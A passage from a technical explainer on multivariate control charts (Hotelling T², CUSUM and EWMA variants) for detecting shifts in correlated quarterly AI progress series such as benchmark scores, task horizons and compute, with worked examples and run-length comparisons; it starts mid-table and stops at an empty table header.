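| What the observer is testing | Distribution | Limit | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any quarter, true parameters known | Chi-squared, p degrees of freedom | Upper α point | 12.84 |
| A new quarter, parameters estimated from the baseline | F, p and m − p degrees of freedom | Upper α point × p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p)) | 34.6 |
| A quarter within the baseline | Beta, with parameters p/2 and (m − p − 1)/2 | Upper α point × (m − 1)² / m | 7.9 |

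The F limit is higher because S is a rough estimate. By chance, 12 quarters may show too little scatter in some direction, and T² then exaggerates any new departure in that direction. With 12 quarters the F limit is 34.6, so the quarter with a T² of 15.34 no longer raises an alarm. The gap between the F and chi-squared limits closes slowly as the baseline grows, and with 100 quarters the F limit would be about 14. Using the chi-squared limit with only 12 quarters raises the false alarm rate far above 0.5%.

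Even a limit of 34.6 is too low for a baseline with a trend. The formula allows for error in each series' estimated mean, but an AI baseline also has an estimated slope, and an error in the slope causes larger forecast errors the further the line extends beyond its data. Standard regression theory gives a limit of about 50 for the first quarter after a 12-quarter baseline, and the limit rises each quarter until the observer refits the line.

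For a quarter inside the baseline, the limit goes down instead. That quarter helped to determine S, so an unusual value inflates the variances that T² divides by. No baseline value of T² can exceed (m − 1)²/m, which is 10.1 for 12 quarters, so testing the baseline against 12.84 would never flag a quarter.

SAS's *Calculating the Chart Statistic* uses a baseline of nearly the same size, 14 observations of impurities, temperature and concentration from a chemical process in its start-up phase. The first observation has an impurity reading of 14.92, while the others lie between 16.71 and 17.60. Its T² of 10.93 exceeds the upper beta limit, which is 7.14 at a rate of 2.5%, and the next largest T² is 5.58. The highest T² possible with 14 observations is 12.07, so the first observation's T² is about nine-tenths of the maximum.

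After such a result the observer looks for a cause and may drop the observation and recalculate, which can take several rounds. In the example with 20 groups in *Multivariate Control Charts*, removing groups 10 and 20 put group 6 above the new limit, so it was removed too. A short AI baseline leaves little room for this, because dropping one of 12 quarters raises the F limit from 34.6 to 39.3, and dropping a second raises it to 46.2. It would be unwise to drop a quarter only because its T² is high, without a reason such as a missing measurement or a revised benchmark. A genuine but unusual quarter is part of how the process behaves, and without it S will be too small.

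Software may choose between the two estimated limits automatically. JMP's *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2025), part of the statistics program's manual, specifies the beta limit when the limits are estimated from the plotted data and the F limit when they are estimated from a separate historical data set. An observer who loads the baseline and the new quarters as a single data set may therefore get the beta limit for the new quarters as well.

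All these limits assume that the residuals are normally distributed and independent from quarter to quarter. For autocorrelated series, one can chart the observations themselves instead of the forecast errors, using a covariance matrix that accounts for the autocorrelation. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues compared the two methods for T² charts and found that charting the observations consistently did better, but they assumed that the time-series model was known.

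### Noncentrality

So far the examples have been single quarters. To find out how quickly the chart detects a lasting change, suppose that the residuals now average δ instead of zero, where δ is a column with one shift for each series. The noncentrality is

λ = δ′S⁻¹δ

or in other words the T² of the shift itself. While the process is in control, T² averages p, and after the shift it averages p + λ. For a given number of series and a given limit, λ is all that the observer needs in order to work out the average run length. As Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, note, the run length of Hotelling's chart depends on the means and the covariance matrix only through this number. Two shifts that look quite different are equally easy to detect if their noncentralities are equal.

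The case of most interest for AI is a general acceleration, in which every series moves c standard deviations above its trend. Each row of the correlation matrix adds up to 1 + (p − 1)ρ, so multiplying the matrix by a column of equal numbers multiplies each of them by that sum. The inverse divides by it, and the noncentrality is

λ = pc² / (1 + (p − 1)ρ)

In the running example this is 3c²/2.2, or 1.36c². It would be 3c² for three independent series and c² for a single series. Three series with correlations of 0.6 therefore provide only about a third more evidence of a shared acceleration than a single series does.

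The table compares this shift with others of the same size per series. The last two columns give the mean number of quarters until an alarm when c is 2, the covariance matrix is known and the limit is 12.84. These numbers, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.

| Shift of c standard deviations | Noncentrality at correlation 0.6 | Noncentrality if independent | Quarters to alarm at correlation 0.6 | Quarters to alarm if independent |
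|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three series up | 1.36c² | 3c² | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| One up, two on trend | 1.82c² | c² | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Two up, one on trend | 2.27c² | 2c² | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Two up, one down | 6.82c² | 3c² | 1.0 | 1.8 |

When every pair of series has the same correlation and it is above 0.5, a shift in one series alone is easier to detect than the same shift in all of them, however many there are. Bubeliny showed this while studying groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together. For two series with a correlation of 0.9, a shift of 1 in one series has the same noncentrality as a shift of 2.24 in the same direction in both, or of 0.51 in opposite directions in each. Bubeliny's simulations gave the same ellipses of equal detectability with as few as five observations in each sample, although the average value of the statistic was much too high.

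### Why a shared acceleration counts for so little

The first row of the table shows that a joint chart can be slower than a chart of one series to detect a general acceleration. With a false alarm rate of 0.5% for both, the chart of one series takes 4.8 quarters on average to catch a jump of two standard deviations, while the joint chart takes 5.4 quarters to catch the same jump in all three series. The two extra series raise the noncentrality only from 4 to 5.5, while the limit rises from 7.88 to 12.84. The limit is higher because noise can carry the point past it in more directions.

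Adding more series would not help much. As p grows, the noncentrality of a shared shift approaches c²/ρ, which is 1.67c² at a correlation of 0.6. Ten such series give 1.56c², and no number of them can reach the 2c² of two independent series. The same effect occurs when decision analysts combine expert opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) explains their result with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the square root of T² when the covariance matrix is known.

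I think the discount is largely right.

A burst of computing power or one outstanding model can temporarily lift all three series without changing any trend, and this happened often enough during the baseline to produce correlations of 0.6. Someone who treats upward bends in all three series in the same quarter as three confirmations is therefore counting much of the same noise three times. But the correlation may also have come from real but temporary surges of progress during the baseline. In that case, S includes those surges as ordinary variation, and the chart will treat another surge of that size as normal.

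The discount explains only part of the slow detection. The rest comes from watching for every kind of change at once. An observer who cares only about shared movement can chart the average of the three residuals, which has a standard deviation of 0.86 in control. A shared jump of two standard deviations moves that average by 2.3 of its own standard deviations, and a chart with limits at ±2.81 signals after 3.1 quarters on average, faster than either T² or a single series. Hotelling likewise accepted that a precisely described defect might call for a region other than the ellipse. But the average of (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) is 0.5, well within the limits, so this chart would miss the quarter that T² detects most easily.

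### Memory, direction and changes in covariance

T² uses only the current quarter's residuals. If they are (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) for four quarters in a row, the chart shows 3.07 each time and stays well below its limit. But if the quarters were independent and in control, their average would be at least this far from zero, as measured by T², only about 0.65% of the time. The MCUSUM and MEWMA charts also use earlier quarters, so they can detect this kind of shift. Using only the current quarter is sometimes an advantage, because earlier quarters cannot mask a sudden jump. Lowry and colleagues therefore recommend always running Hotelling's chart alongside the other two.

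Squaring also removes the direction of the residuals. Residuals of (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) both give a T² of 15.34, although the first means weak models despite plentiful computing power and the second means strong models despite a shortage of it. Because all the correlations in the example are equal, T² is also the same when the series with the opposite sign is the benchmark index or the time horizon. Six different patterns therefore produce the same value, and the observer has to check the residuals, or split T² by series, to tell them apart.

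T² can signal when no trend has changed, because it also responds to changes in the covariance matrix. Nascimento and colleagues give an extreme example in which the correlation between two variables suddenly changes from 0.9 to −1, so that when one is above its mean, the other is equally far below. The means and variances stay the same, so separate charts with three-sigma limits each still signal about once in 370 observations. The T² chart, set to a false alarm rate of 1%, signals after two observations on average.

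A milder version could easily happen in AI. Suppose the correlations in the running example fall from 0.6 to zero, perhaps because companies start to spend more of their computing power on serving users than on training, while the trends and variances stay the same. The probability of an alarm rises from 0.5% to about 8.5% a quarter, or from one alarm every 50 years on average to one every three. If measurement instead becomes noisier, so that all three standard deviations grow by 25% while the correlations stay at 0.6, the probability rises to about 4% a quarter.

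Bersimis and colleagues warn that the assumption of constant covariance is generally untrue and that users must check it. They describe separate charts for monitoring the covariance matrix, but the main ones estimate a new matrix each period from several observations, and a quarterly AI series has only one per period. The observer can instead check the residuals in the quarters after an alarm. The residuals should stay on the same side of zero if a trend has shifted, but the series will keep separating in different directions if the correlations have weakened.

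## Multivariate CUSUM charts: adding up small, lasting shifts

T² is calculated from one quarter at a time, so a modest rise in all the series can last for years without raising an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the departures from trend until their total is too large to be noise.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows the simplest version, a running total of deviations from a mean of 50. The total stays near zero for seven samples and starts to climb at the eighth, where the mean increases. A running total of pure noise also wanders, though, and it wanders further the longer it runs, so no fixed limit would suit it. The statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 by subtracting a small allowance at each step and never letting the total fall below zero:

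Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

Here zₙ is the standardised residual in quarter n, C starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when C exceeds the limit h. (In this formula k and h are settings of the chart, no longer the compute and horizon residuals.)

While the series is in control, the allowance k lowers the total by an average of k each quarter, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the series moves δ standard deviations above its trend, the total rises by an average of δ − k each quarter. Observers usually set k to half the shift they most want to detect, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. The limit h then sets the false alarm rate. SAS describes choosing h and k together to get the desired average run lengths on target and after a given shift.

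A formula by David Siegmund makes the choice easy. If z has a standard deviation of 1 and exceeds the allowance by μ on average (a negative number while the process is in control), then

ARL ≈ (e^(−2μb) + 2μb − 1) / (2μ²), with b = h + 1.166

For k = 0.5 and an in-control ARL of 200, h is 3.49, and the chart takes 7.3 quarters on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 1, h falls to 1.84, and the chart takes about 9 quarters to detect the same shift but is slightly faster for a shift of two standard deviations. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018) checked the formula by simulation in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*. It is accurate to within about 2% for shifts of up to 1.5 standard deviations but understates the delay for larger ones.

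This CUSUM detects only rises. To detect falls as well, the observer runs a second CUSUM on −z and raises both limits to 4.16, which keeps the combined in-control ARL at 200. The pair detects a shift of one standard deviation in 8.7 quarters on average, compared with 28 for an ordinary chart with limits at ±2.81.

### Extending the sum to several series

Page's formula doesn't apply directly to vectors, because the larger of zero and a vector has no obvious meaning. Statisticians have tried two solutions. One turns each quarter's residuals into a single number and adds up the numbers. The other adds up the residual vectors and measures the length of the total.

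R. B. Crosier proposed one chart of each kind in 1988. The scalar chart adds up T, the square root of T²:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Tₙ − k)

According to Bersimis and colleagues, Crosier found that the best k for this chart is close to the square root of the number of series, which is about 1.73 for three series.

For the vector chart, let the length of any column v be ‖v‖ = √(v′S⁻¹v), which is the T of that column. Each quarter the observer adds the new residuals to the previous total and shrinks the result towards zero by k:

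uₙ = vₙ₋₁ + xₙ

vₙ = uₙ (1 − k/‖uₙ‖) if ‖uₙ‖ is greater than k, and otherwise vₙ = 0

The chart raises an alarm when ‖vₙ‖ exceeds h. The shrinkage shortens the total without changing its direction, so v still points in the direction the series have moved.

J. J. Pignatiello and G. C. Runger added two more charts in 1990, MC1 and MC2. MC1 also works with vectors. It adds up the residuals since the chart last stood at zero, takes the length of that sum, D, and subtracts the whole allowance at once:

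MC1ₙ = max(0, ‖Dₙ‖ − k nₙ)

where nₙ is the number of quarters in the sum. MC2 adds up T²:

MC2ₙ = max(0, MC2ₙ₋₁ + T²ₙ − k), with k = p + λ/2

where λ is the noncentrality of the shift to be detected.

Adding vectors works better than adding T or T², because noise in opposite directions cancels. Suppose all three residuals are +1.5 in one quarter and −1.5 in the next. The vectors sum to zero, but T² is 3.07 both times, and MC2 adds both values. A shift of one standard deviation in all three series of the running example raises T² by 1.36 on average, only 0.56 of its in-control standard deviation of 2.45. Bersimis and colleagues report that Crosier, and later Pignatiello and Runger, found poor run lengths for scalar charts of this kind.

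A sum of T² is better suited to detecting an increase in all the variances and covariances by a common factor. Healy derived the best CUSUM for this, and it also adds up T² and subtracts a constant. For three series whose standard deviations all grow by 25%, the constant is 3.72. The MC2 chart for the shift in the previous paragraph subtracts 3.68, which makes the two charts almost identical. An alarm from MC2 could therefore equally well mean that the measurements have become noisier.

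### Published run lengths

Chen and colleagues simulated Crosier's vector chart again, with 10,000 runs for each setting, because the original results were nearly 25 years old and Crosier had published the run lengths only as graphs. Most of Crosier's limits for an in-control ARL of 200 changed little. The limit for five series changed the most, from 9.46 to 9.38.

The table gives the mean number of observations until an alarm, with k = 0.5 and an in-control ARL of about 200 throughout. The size of a shift is the square root of its noncentrality. The T² column was calculated for two series with a control limit of 10.60.

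| Size of shift | T², p = 2 | Vector CUSUM, p = 2, h = 5.49 | p = 5, h = 9.38 | p = 10, h = 14.92 | p = 20, h = 24.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 201 | 200 | 199 | 201 |
| 0.5 | 116 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 42.6 | 56.3 |
| 1 | 42 | 9.9 | 13.5 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| 1.5 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 9.0 |

The vector CUSUM detects a shift of size 1 in two series four times as fast as T². T² is slightly faster for a shift of size 3, because one quarter's data is often enough to reveal a jump that large, while the CUSUM still has to build up to its limit. Extra series slow both charts unless they add to the noncentrality.

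MC1 performs much like Crosier's vector chart. Bersimis and colleagues say MC1 has somewhat better run lengths, while Chen and colleagues call the two charts very close. TIBCO's *Multivariate Quality Control Computational Details* describes a statistics program that uses MC1 with k fixed at 0.5 and finds the control limits by simulation. MEWMA charts, which smooth the residuals instead of adding them up, detect small shifts about as quickly.

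All these figures assume a known covariance matrix and independent quarters. *Properties of multivariate control charts with estimated parameters*, by Champ and Jones-Farmer, reports simulations for estimated matrices. *The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data* (Wu, 2006) drops the assumption of independence. When two series each had an autocorrelation of 0.5, Crosier's chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5.485 had an in-control ARL of 22 instead of 200. With quarterly data, that is a false alarm every five and a half years instead of every 50. Stronger positive autocorrelation in one series reduced the ARL to 14. Negative autocorrelation lengthened it, but AI residuals are unlikely to alternate between high and low from quarter to quarter.

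### When the direction is known

The vector charts allow for a shift in any direction, but J. D. Healy showed in 1987 that an observer who knows the direction in advance can do better with a CUSUM of a single series.

The argument starts from a comparison of two hypotheses. Either the residuals still average zero, or they now average δ. For normally distributed residuals, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the second hypothesis and the first is

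δ′S⁻¹x − λ/2

Page's recursion, applied to this number, adds up the evidence for a shift and resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Dividing by √λ rescales the number so that the score, z = δ′S⁻¹x/√λ, has a standard deviation of 1. The score averages zero in control and √λ after the shift, and the allowance is half that shift, √λ/2. Everything known about the CUSUM for one series then applies, including Siegmund's formula.

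For a general acceleration in the running example, δ is a column with the same rise, c, in every series. Multiplying it by the inverse matrix divides each entry by 2.2, so δ′S⁻¹x is c times the sum of the residuals, divided by 2.2. The square root of the noncentrality is 1.17c. The c cancels, leaving

z = (benchmark residual + horizon residual + compute residual) / 2.57

The 2.57 is also the standard deviation of the sum, since the three variances of 1 and six covariances of 0.6 add up to 6.6, whose square root is 2.57. The three series have equal weights because their correlations are equal. If compute were less correlated with the other two, it would get a larger weight.

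The size of the rise affects only the allowance, k. For a rise of one standard deviation in each series, the best k is 0.58. Using 0.5 instead, with h = 3.49, adds less than 0.1 quarters to the mean delay.

### Six quarters by hand

In this illustration, all three series shift to one standard deviation above trend just before the first quarter, so their residuals vary randomly around a new mean of 1. The vector CUSUM has k = 0.5 and a limit of about 6.9, interpolated between the published limits for two and five series.

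| Quarter | Benchmark, horizon, compute | Score z | CUSUM of z (limit 3.49) | Vector CUSUM (limit about 6.9) | T² (limit 12.84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 2.17 |
| 2 | −0.4, 0.5, −0.8 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.9, 1.2, 2.0 | 1.99 | 1.49 | 1.9 | 4.89 |
| 4 | 0.8, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.05 | 2.04 | 2.6 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 1.3, 0.3, 1.1 | 1.05 | 2.59 | 3.1 | 2.50 |
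| 6 | 0.9, 1.6, 1.4 | 1.52 | 3.61 | 4.0 | 2.95 |

In the first quarter the residuals add up to 3.2. Dividing by 2.57 gives 1.25, and subtracting the allowance leaves a total of 0.75. The poor second quarter would lower the total to −0.02, so the chart resets it to zero. Four good quarters then raise it to 3.61, which triggers an alarm.

T² peaks at 4.89, well below its limit. An in-control process would exceed that value in about 18% of quarters. MC2 does no better. With its allowance of 3.68, it reaches 1.21 in the third quarter and is back at zero by the fifth. The vector CUSUM is climbing steadily, but at this rate it needs another four or five quarters to reach its limit, which has to be higher because noise can add up in any direction, not only upwards.

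The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. It was last at zero in the second quarter, which suggests that the shift began in the third, two quarters later than it actually did. The average score since then is 1.40, although the true mean is 1.17. Estimates made when an alarm sounds tend to be too high, because a chance run of high scores triggers the alarm sooner.

These are the delays in quarters for detecting a shared rise, averaged over many repetitions, with every chart set to an in-control ARL of 200. The vector CUSUM figures are ranges read from the published results for two and five series.

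| Rise in every series | T² | Average of the three, limits ±2.81 | Vector CUSUM | CUSUM of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 113 | 74 | 23 to 30 | 17 |
| 1 standard deviation | 38 | 20 | 8 to 11 | 5.9 |
| 2 standard deviations | 5.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 to 5.2 | 2.6 |

The comparison unfairly favors the chart in the last column because that chart doesn't detect falls. With a second CUSUM for falls and both limits set to 4.16, the delay in the middle row is 6.9 quarters, still less than a fifth of the delay for T².

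A real acceleration of AI would probably appear as a steeper trend, with residuals that grow each quarter, rather than as a jump. If each series' residual grows by 0.25 standard deviations per quarter and there is no noise, the CUSUM of z passes its limit in the seventh quarter and T² passes its limit in the thirteenth. The baseline must stay fixed in the meantime, because refitting it to include the new quarters would absorb part of the change.

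### Charts for any direction and charts for acceleration

Like T², the vector CUSUMs are directionally invariant, which means their ability to detect a shift depends on its noncentrality and not on its direction. This is useful when every kind of departure matters, but someone who only wants to know whether AI is accelerating will also get alarms about slowdowns. The statistician Fassò objects to T² for this reason when only increases matter, and adds that it is also less efficient at detecting them.

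Several designs compromise between charts for shifts in any direction and Healy's chart for a single direction. Chen and colleagues propose a Healy-type chart that needs no known direction. It assumes the shift is spread over all the principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the residuals. In their simulations, the chart detects a shift of size 1 in about 7.3 observations, whether there are two series or 20, and is faster than Crosier's chart at every setting.

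But those simulated shifts lie in the direction the chart is designed to detect. In the running example, a shared rise lies entirely along one component, so the chart's score increases by only 0.67 instead of 1.17. Siegmund's formula then gives a delay of about 14 quarters, longer than for Crosier's chart. Even this delay requires the component to point upwards, and the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

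Dean Follmann's simpler compromise keeps T² but counts an alarm only if the residuals add up to more than zero. The observer sets the limit for twice the desired false alarm rate. For three series, this lowers the limit from 12.84 to 11.34 and the mean delay in detecting a shared jump of two standard deviations from 5.4 quarters to 4.0. The chart still raises an alarm for residuals of (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) but no longer does for (−1.5, −1.5, 1.5).

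In *Directionally-Sensitive Multivariate Control Charts in Practice*, Yahav and Shmueli (2012) compared Follmann's method with one by Testik and Runger, which finds the non-negative shifts that best fit the residuals. They added upward spikes to one of two series and downward spikes to the other on the same days. Follmann's version of T² missed many of the rises because the falls cancelled them in the sum. Testik and Runger's charts raised alarms even when the only spikes were downward.

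The correlation between the series can explain that second result. If two series usually move together and one drops while the other stays on trend, the other is higher than expected given the drop, and a rise in it becomes the best available explanation. The same could happen on an AI chart if computing power fell below trend while benchmark scores stayed on trend.

### The disease surveillance test

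Health departments, like observers of AI, follow many correlated series, such as daily visits to several hospitals, and want to detect increases. In *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance* (2007), Fricker adapted Crosier's vector CUSUM for them with one change, which sets any negative entry in the total to zero after the shrinkage. A falling series therefore cannot build up a negative total, and the chart can still detect a rise in one series while others decline.

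Fricker first compared the charts on six simulated series with an in-control ARL of 100. The modified chart usually detected increases in the means faster than Crosier's original, especially when more series were affected. The original was faster for small shifts in a few highly correlated series. At a correlation of 0.6, as in the running example, it was up to about six observations faster when only one or two series rose slightly. The modified chart did better than six separate one-sided CUSUMs for small shifts and slightly worse for some larger ones.

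The second test used daily counts of patients with respiratory complaints at five hospitals in one metropolitan area. Fricker estimated the means and the covariance matrix from the first six months and monitored the next two years. The modified chart signalled five times. For four of these signals, a separate CUSUM for one of the hospitals also signalled within a day. The other signal came in February 2003, when several hospitals showed slight increases but no separate chart signalled. That April, one separate chart signalled without the modified chart. Four of the modified chart's five signals matched official reports of influenza. The first, in November 2002, did not and was probably false.

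Fricker then added artificial outbreaks to the real counts, starting one on every possible day. Separate charts were slightly better when the outbreak affected one hospital, and the joint chart was slightly better when it affected three or five. The gap narrowed when the outbreak grew gradually, which is the more realistic case for AI trends. So the evidence for a joint chart is weaker on real data than in simulation. Fricker could not tell whether this was due to autocorrelation, the estimated covariance matrix, the settings or chance.

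Even the better charts were slow. Fricker warns that they might take 10 to 20 periods to detect an attack that raised the mean by one standard deviation. That delay would be up to three weeks for a health department that counts patients daily, but two and a half to five years for an observer with quarterly data. To detect the shift that quickly, the observer would also have to accept a false alarm every 25 years.

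The modified chart is also harder to set up. The limits for T² and for Crosier's original chart depend only on the number of series and the desired ARL, so the observer can take them from published tables. Fricker's limit also depends on the correlations, so the observer must find it by simulation for each covariance matrix.

### What an aimed chart misses

The CUSUM of z responds only to the sum of the residuals. The table compares it with T² for several lasting shifts in the running example, again with a known covariance matrix and an in-control ARL of 200.

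| Shift, in standard deviations | Change in mean of z | Mean quarters, CUSUM of z | Mean quarters, T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three up 1 | +1.17 | 5.9 | 38 |
| Benchmark up 2, others on trend | +0.78 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Benchmark and horizon up 1.5, compute down 1.5 | +0.58 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Benchmark up 2, compute down 2, horizon on trend | 0 | 200 | 1.1 |
| All three down 1 | −1.17 | practically never | 38 |

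The fourth row shows the most serious gap. If better training methods raised benchmark scores while a chip shortage held back computing power, the aimed CUSUM would signal no sooner than if nothing had happened. The slow response in the second row may do less harm, because a rise in the benchmark index alone could come from a change in the tests.

Adding charts for other directions closes some of these gaps. D. M. Hawkins proposed one CUSUM for each series, applied to the part of its residual that the other series do not predict. In the running example, the observer would subtract 0.375 times the sum of the other two residuals from the benchmark's residual, then divide the result by 0.74 to get the benchmark's score. That chart is designed to detect a change in the benchmark alone, so the observer would need three charts, one for each series, with higher limits to keep down the combined false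 alarm rate.

The observer also has to choose the direction before seeing the residuals. The largest squared score over all possible directions is exactly T², so an observer who picks the direction that best fits the quarter's residuals and tests its squared score against the one-series limit of 7.88 is using T² with the wrong limit. This raises the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 4.9% a quarter, or about one false alarm every five years.

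For AI trends, it seems best to run the CUSUM aimed at acceleration together with a T² chart for everything else, much as Lowry and colleagues advise for the undirected charts. Setting each chart to an in-control ARL of 400 quarters, with limits of 4.16 for the CUSUM and 14.3 for T², gives the pair an in-control ARL of about 200. The pair takes about 6.9 quarters to detect a shared rise of one standard deviation, instead of 5.9, but it can also catch the divergences in the middle rows.

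## Multivariate EWMA charts: smoothing before combining

A CUSUM adds up departures from trend, while an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) averages them, giving the most weight to the latest quarter and a little less to each quarter before it. Roberts described the EWMA chart for one series in 1959, and Lowry and colleagues extended it to several series in 1992.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, illustrate the EWMA chart for one series with 19 simulated observations, whose mean rises by about one standard deviation after the tenth. Each new average is a quarter of the latest observation plus three quarters of the previous average. The average passes its limit at the sixteenth observation, while a chart of the individual values, set to the same in-control ARL of 500, gives no alarm. To detect a shift of one standard deviation,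 the EWMA chart takes 10.9 observations on average and the chart of individual values takes 54.6.

### From residuals to a charted value

For several series, the observer smooths the whole column of residuals, xₜ:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, with z₀ = 0

From here on, λ is the smoothing constant, a number between 0 and 1, rather than the noncentrality. zₜ is a column of smoothed residuals rather than the acceleration score from the CUSUM.

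Written out in full, zₜ is λ times xₜ, plus λ(1 − λ) times xₜ₋₁, plus λ(1 − λ)² times xₜ₋₂, and so on. If the quarters are independent, the variances add up with the squares of these weights, and the covariance matrix of zₜ is

λ[1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] / (2 − λ) × S

The term in square brackets approaches 1 as t grows, leaving the long-run form λ/(2 − λ) × S. With λ = 0.1, this is S/19, so a smoothed residual has a standard deviation of 0.23. Smoothing shrinks the variances and covariances by the same factor, so the correlations stay at 0.6.

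The charted value is the T² of the smoothed column, measured with its own covariance matrix. In the long-run form it is

(2 − λ)/λ × zₜ′S⁻¹zₜ

If λ = 1, then zₜ is simply xₜ, the factor in front is 1, and the chart is Hotelling's T² chart.

### Six quarters with a small shift

The table uses a λ of 0.1 and the residuals from the CUSUM illustration, in which all three series have moved to one standard deviation above trend. For three series at this λ, *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (Knoth, 2018) gives a limit of 10.78, with the long-run covariance and an in-control ARL of 200.

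| Quarter | Benchmark, horizon, compute | Smoothed residuals | Charted value, long-run covariance | Charted value, exact covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.14, 0.07, 0.11 | 0.41 | 2.17 |
| 2 | −0.4, 0.5, −0.8 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.9, 1.2, 2.0 | 0.27, 0.22, 0.22 | 1.51 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 0.8, 1.5, 0.4 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.24 | 2.70 | 4.73 |
| 5 | 1.3, 0.3, 1.1 | 0.42, 0.34, 0.32 | 3.63 | 5.58 |
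| 6 | 0.9, 1.6, 1.4 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.43 | 5.42 | 7.56 |

The smoothed benchmark residual starts at 0.1 × 1.4, or 0.14. In the second quarter it becomes 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × (−0.4), or 0.086. By the sixth quarter the three smoothed residuals average 0.456. The shared part of T² is 3 × 0.456²/2.2, and the disagreement part is close to zero. Multiplying their sum by 19 gives 5.42.

The smoothed residuals are still less than half the true shift because 53% of the weight is on the starting value of zero. Dividing 0.456 by the remaining 47% gives 0.97, which is a good estimate of the new mean.

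Neither version has raised an alarm after six quarters. If every later residual were exactly 1, the version with the long-run covariance would pass its limit in the eleventh quarter, about when the vector CUSUM would. The exact version would pass its limit in the ninth, even though it needs a slightly higher limit to keep its ARL at 200. The long-run form is slower to signal because it overstates how much zₜ varies in the early quarters. Lucas and Saccucci correct for this in one series by running two averages, one starting above zero and one below, but they say the method does not extend easily to several series.

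Many observers of AI would start a chart because they already suspect a change, so the exact form suits them better. Choi, Lee and Hawkins (2002), in *A General Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, make a similar point about factories, where a process is often off target when monitoring starts. They also use the residuals of the other series when smoothing each one. For a small shift (size 0.4, where size is the square root of the noncentrality) shared equally by four series, this cut the mean delay from about 60 observations to 45. With quarterly data, however, 45 observations take more than 11 years, and how quickly the modified chart detects a shift depends on the shift's direction.

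### Choosing λ and the limit

With a smaller λ, the chart gives more weight to older data. In the table, the half-life is the time it takes for the weight on a quarter's data to halve, and the last column gives the length of an ordinary average with the same variance.

| λ | Weight on the latest four quarters | Half-life, in quarters | Equivalent ordinary average, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 13.5 | 39 |
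| 0.1 | 34% | 6.6 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 3.1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 1 | 3 |

The best λ depends on the size of the shift the observer wants to catch. For one series and an in-control ARL of 300, Lucas and Saccucci find that the best λ is about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.15 for one standard deviation, 0.4 for two and 0.7 for three. The best λ is lower if the in-control ARL is longer.

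When several series are monitored, Knoth recommends a λ between 0.1 and 0.2 for a shift of size 1. The best λ falls slightly as the number of series grows. In their 1997 design study, Prabhu and Runger proposed, for an in-control ARL of 500, a λ of 0.105 for four series and 0.085 for ten. Knoth's more accurate calculation changed these values by only 0.001.

Many users set λ = 0.1 by default. *An Adaptive Multivariate Functional EWMA Control Chart* (2024), which deals with charts of whole curves, tested this choice on shifts of six sizes. Both λ = 0.1 and a chart without memory performed very poorly overall, and the paper recommends caution with either unless the shift size is known in advance.

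For quarterly AI data, λ = 0.2 seems a better default than λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, over a third of the weight eventually falls on quarters more than two and a half years old, and most people would want to learn that a trend had changed sooner than that.

Once λ is fixed, the limit depends only on the number of series and the in-control ARL. For λ = 0.1 and an ARL of 200, Knoth's limits are 8.64 for two series, 10.78 for three, 12.73 for four and 22.67 for ten. With three series, the limit rises with λ until it reaches the T² limit of 12.84 at λ = 1. The R package spc implements Knoth's methods and can calculate limits for other settings, but Lawson's *Multivariate EWMA Control Chart* documents an R function that fixes λ at 0.1.

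A λ chosen for quarterly data is wrong for monthly data. Reynolds and Stoumbos (2008), in *An Investigation of Combinations of Multivariate Shewhart and MEWMA Control Charts*, convert it so that the total weight on a given stretch of time stays the same. A quarterly λ of 0.2 becomes a monthly λ of 1 − 0.8^(1/3), or about 0.07. A default of 0.1 for monthly data is equivalent to 0.27 for quarterly data.

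### Run lengths compared with the other charts

Lowry and colleagues concluded in 1992 that the MEWMA chart's average run lengths (ARLs) are similar to those of MCUSUM charts. Newer, more accurate figures agree. The table gives the mean number of observations until an alarm, with an in-control ARL of about 200 and λ = 0.1. The MEWMA columns come from Knoth, and the CUSUM column comes from Chen and colleagues' simulation of Crosier's chart. Knoth also gives the T² figure for a shift of size 1, and the other T² figures come from the same formula.

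| Size of shift | Vector CUSUM, two series | MEWMA, two series | MEWMA, three series | T², three series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
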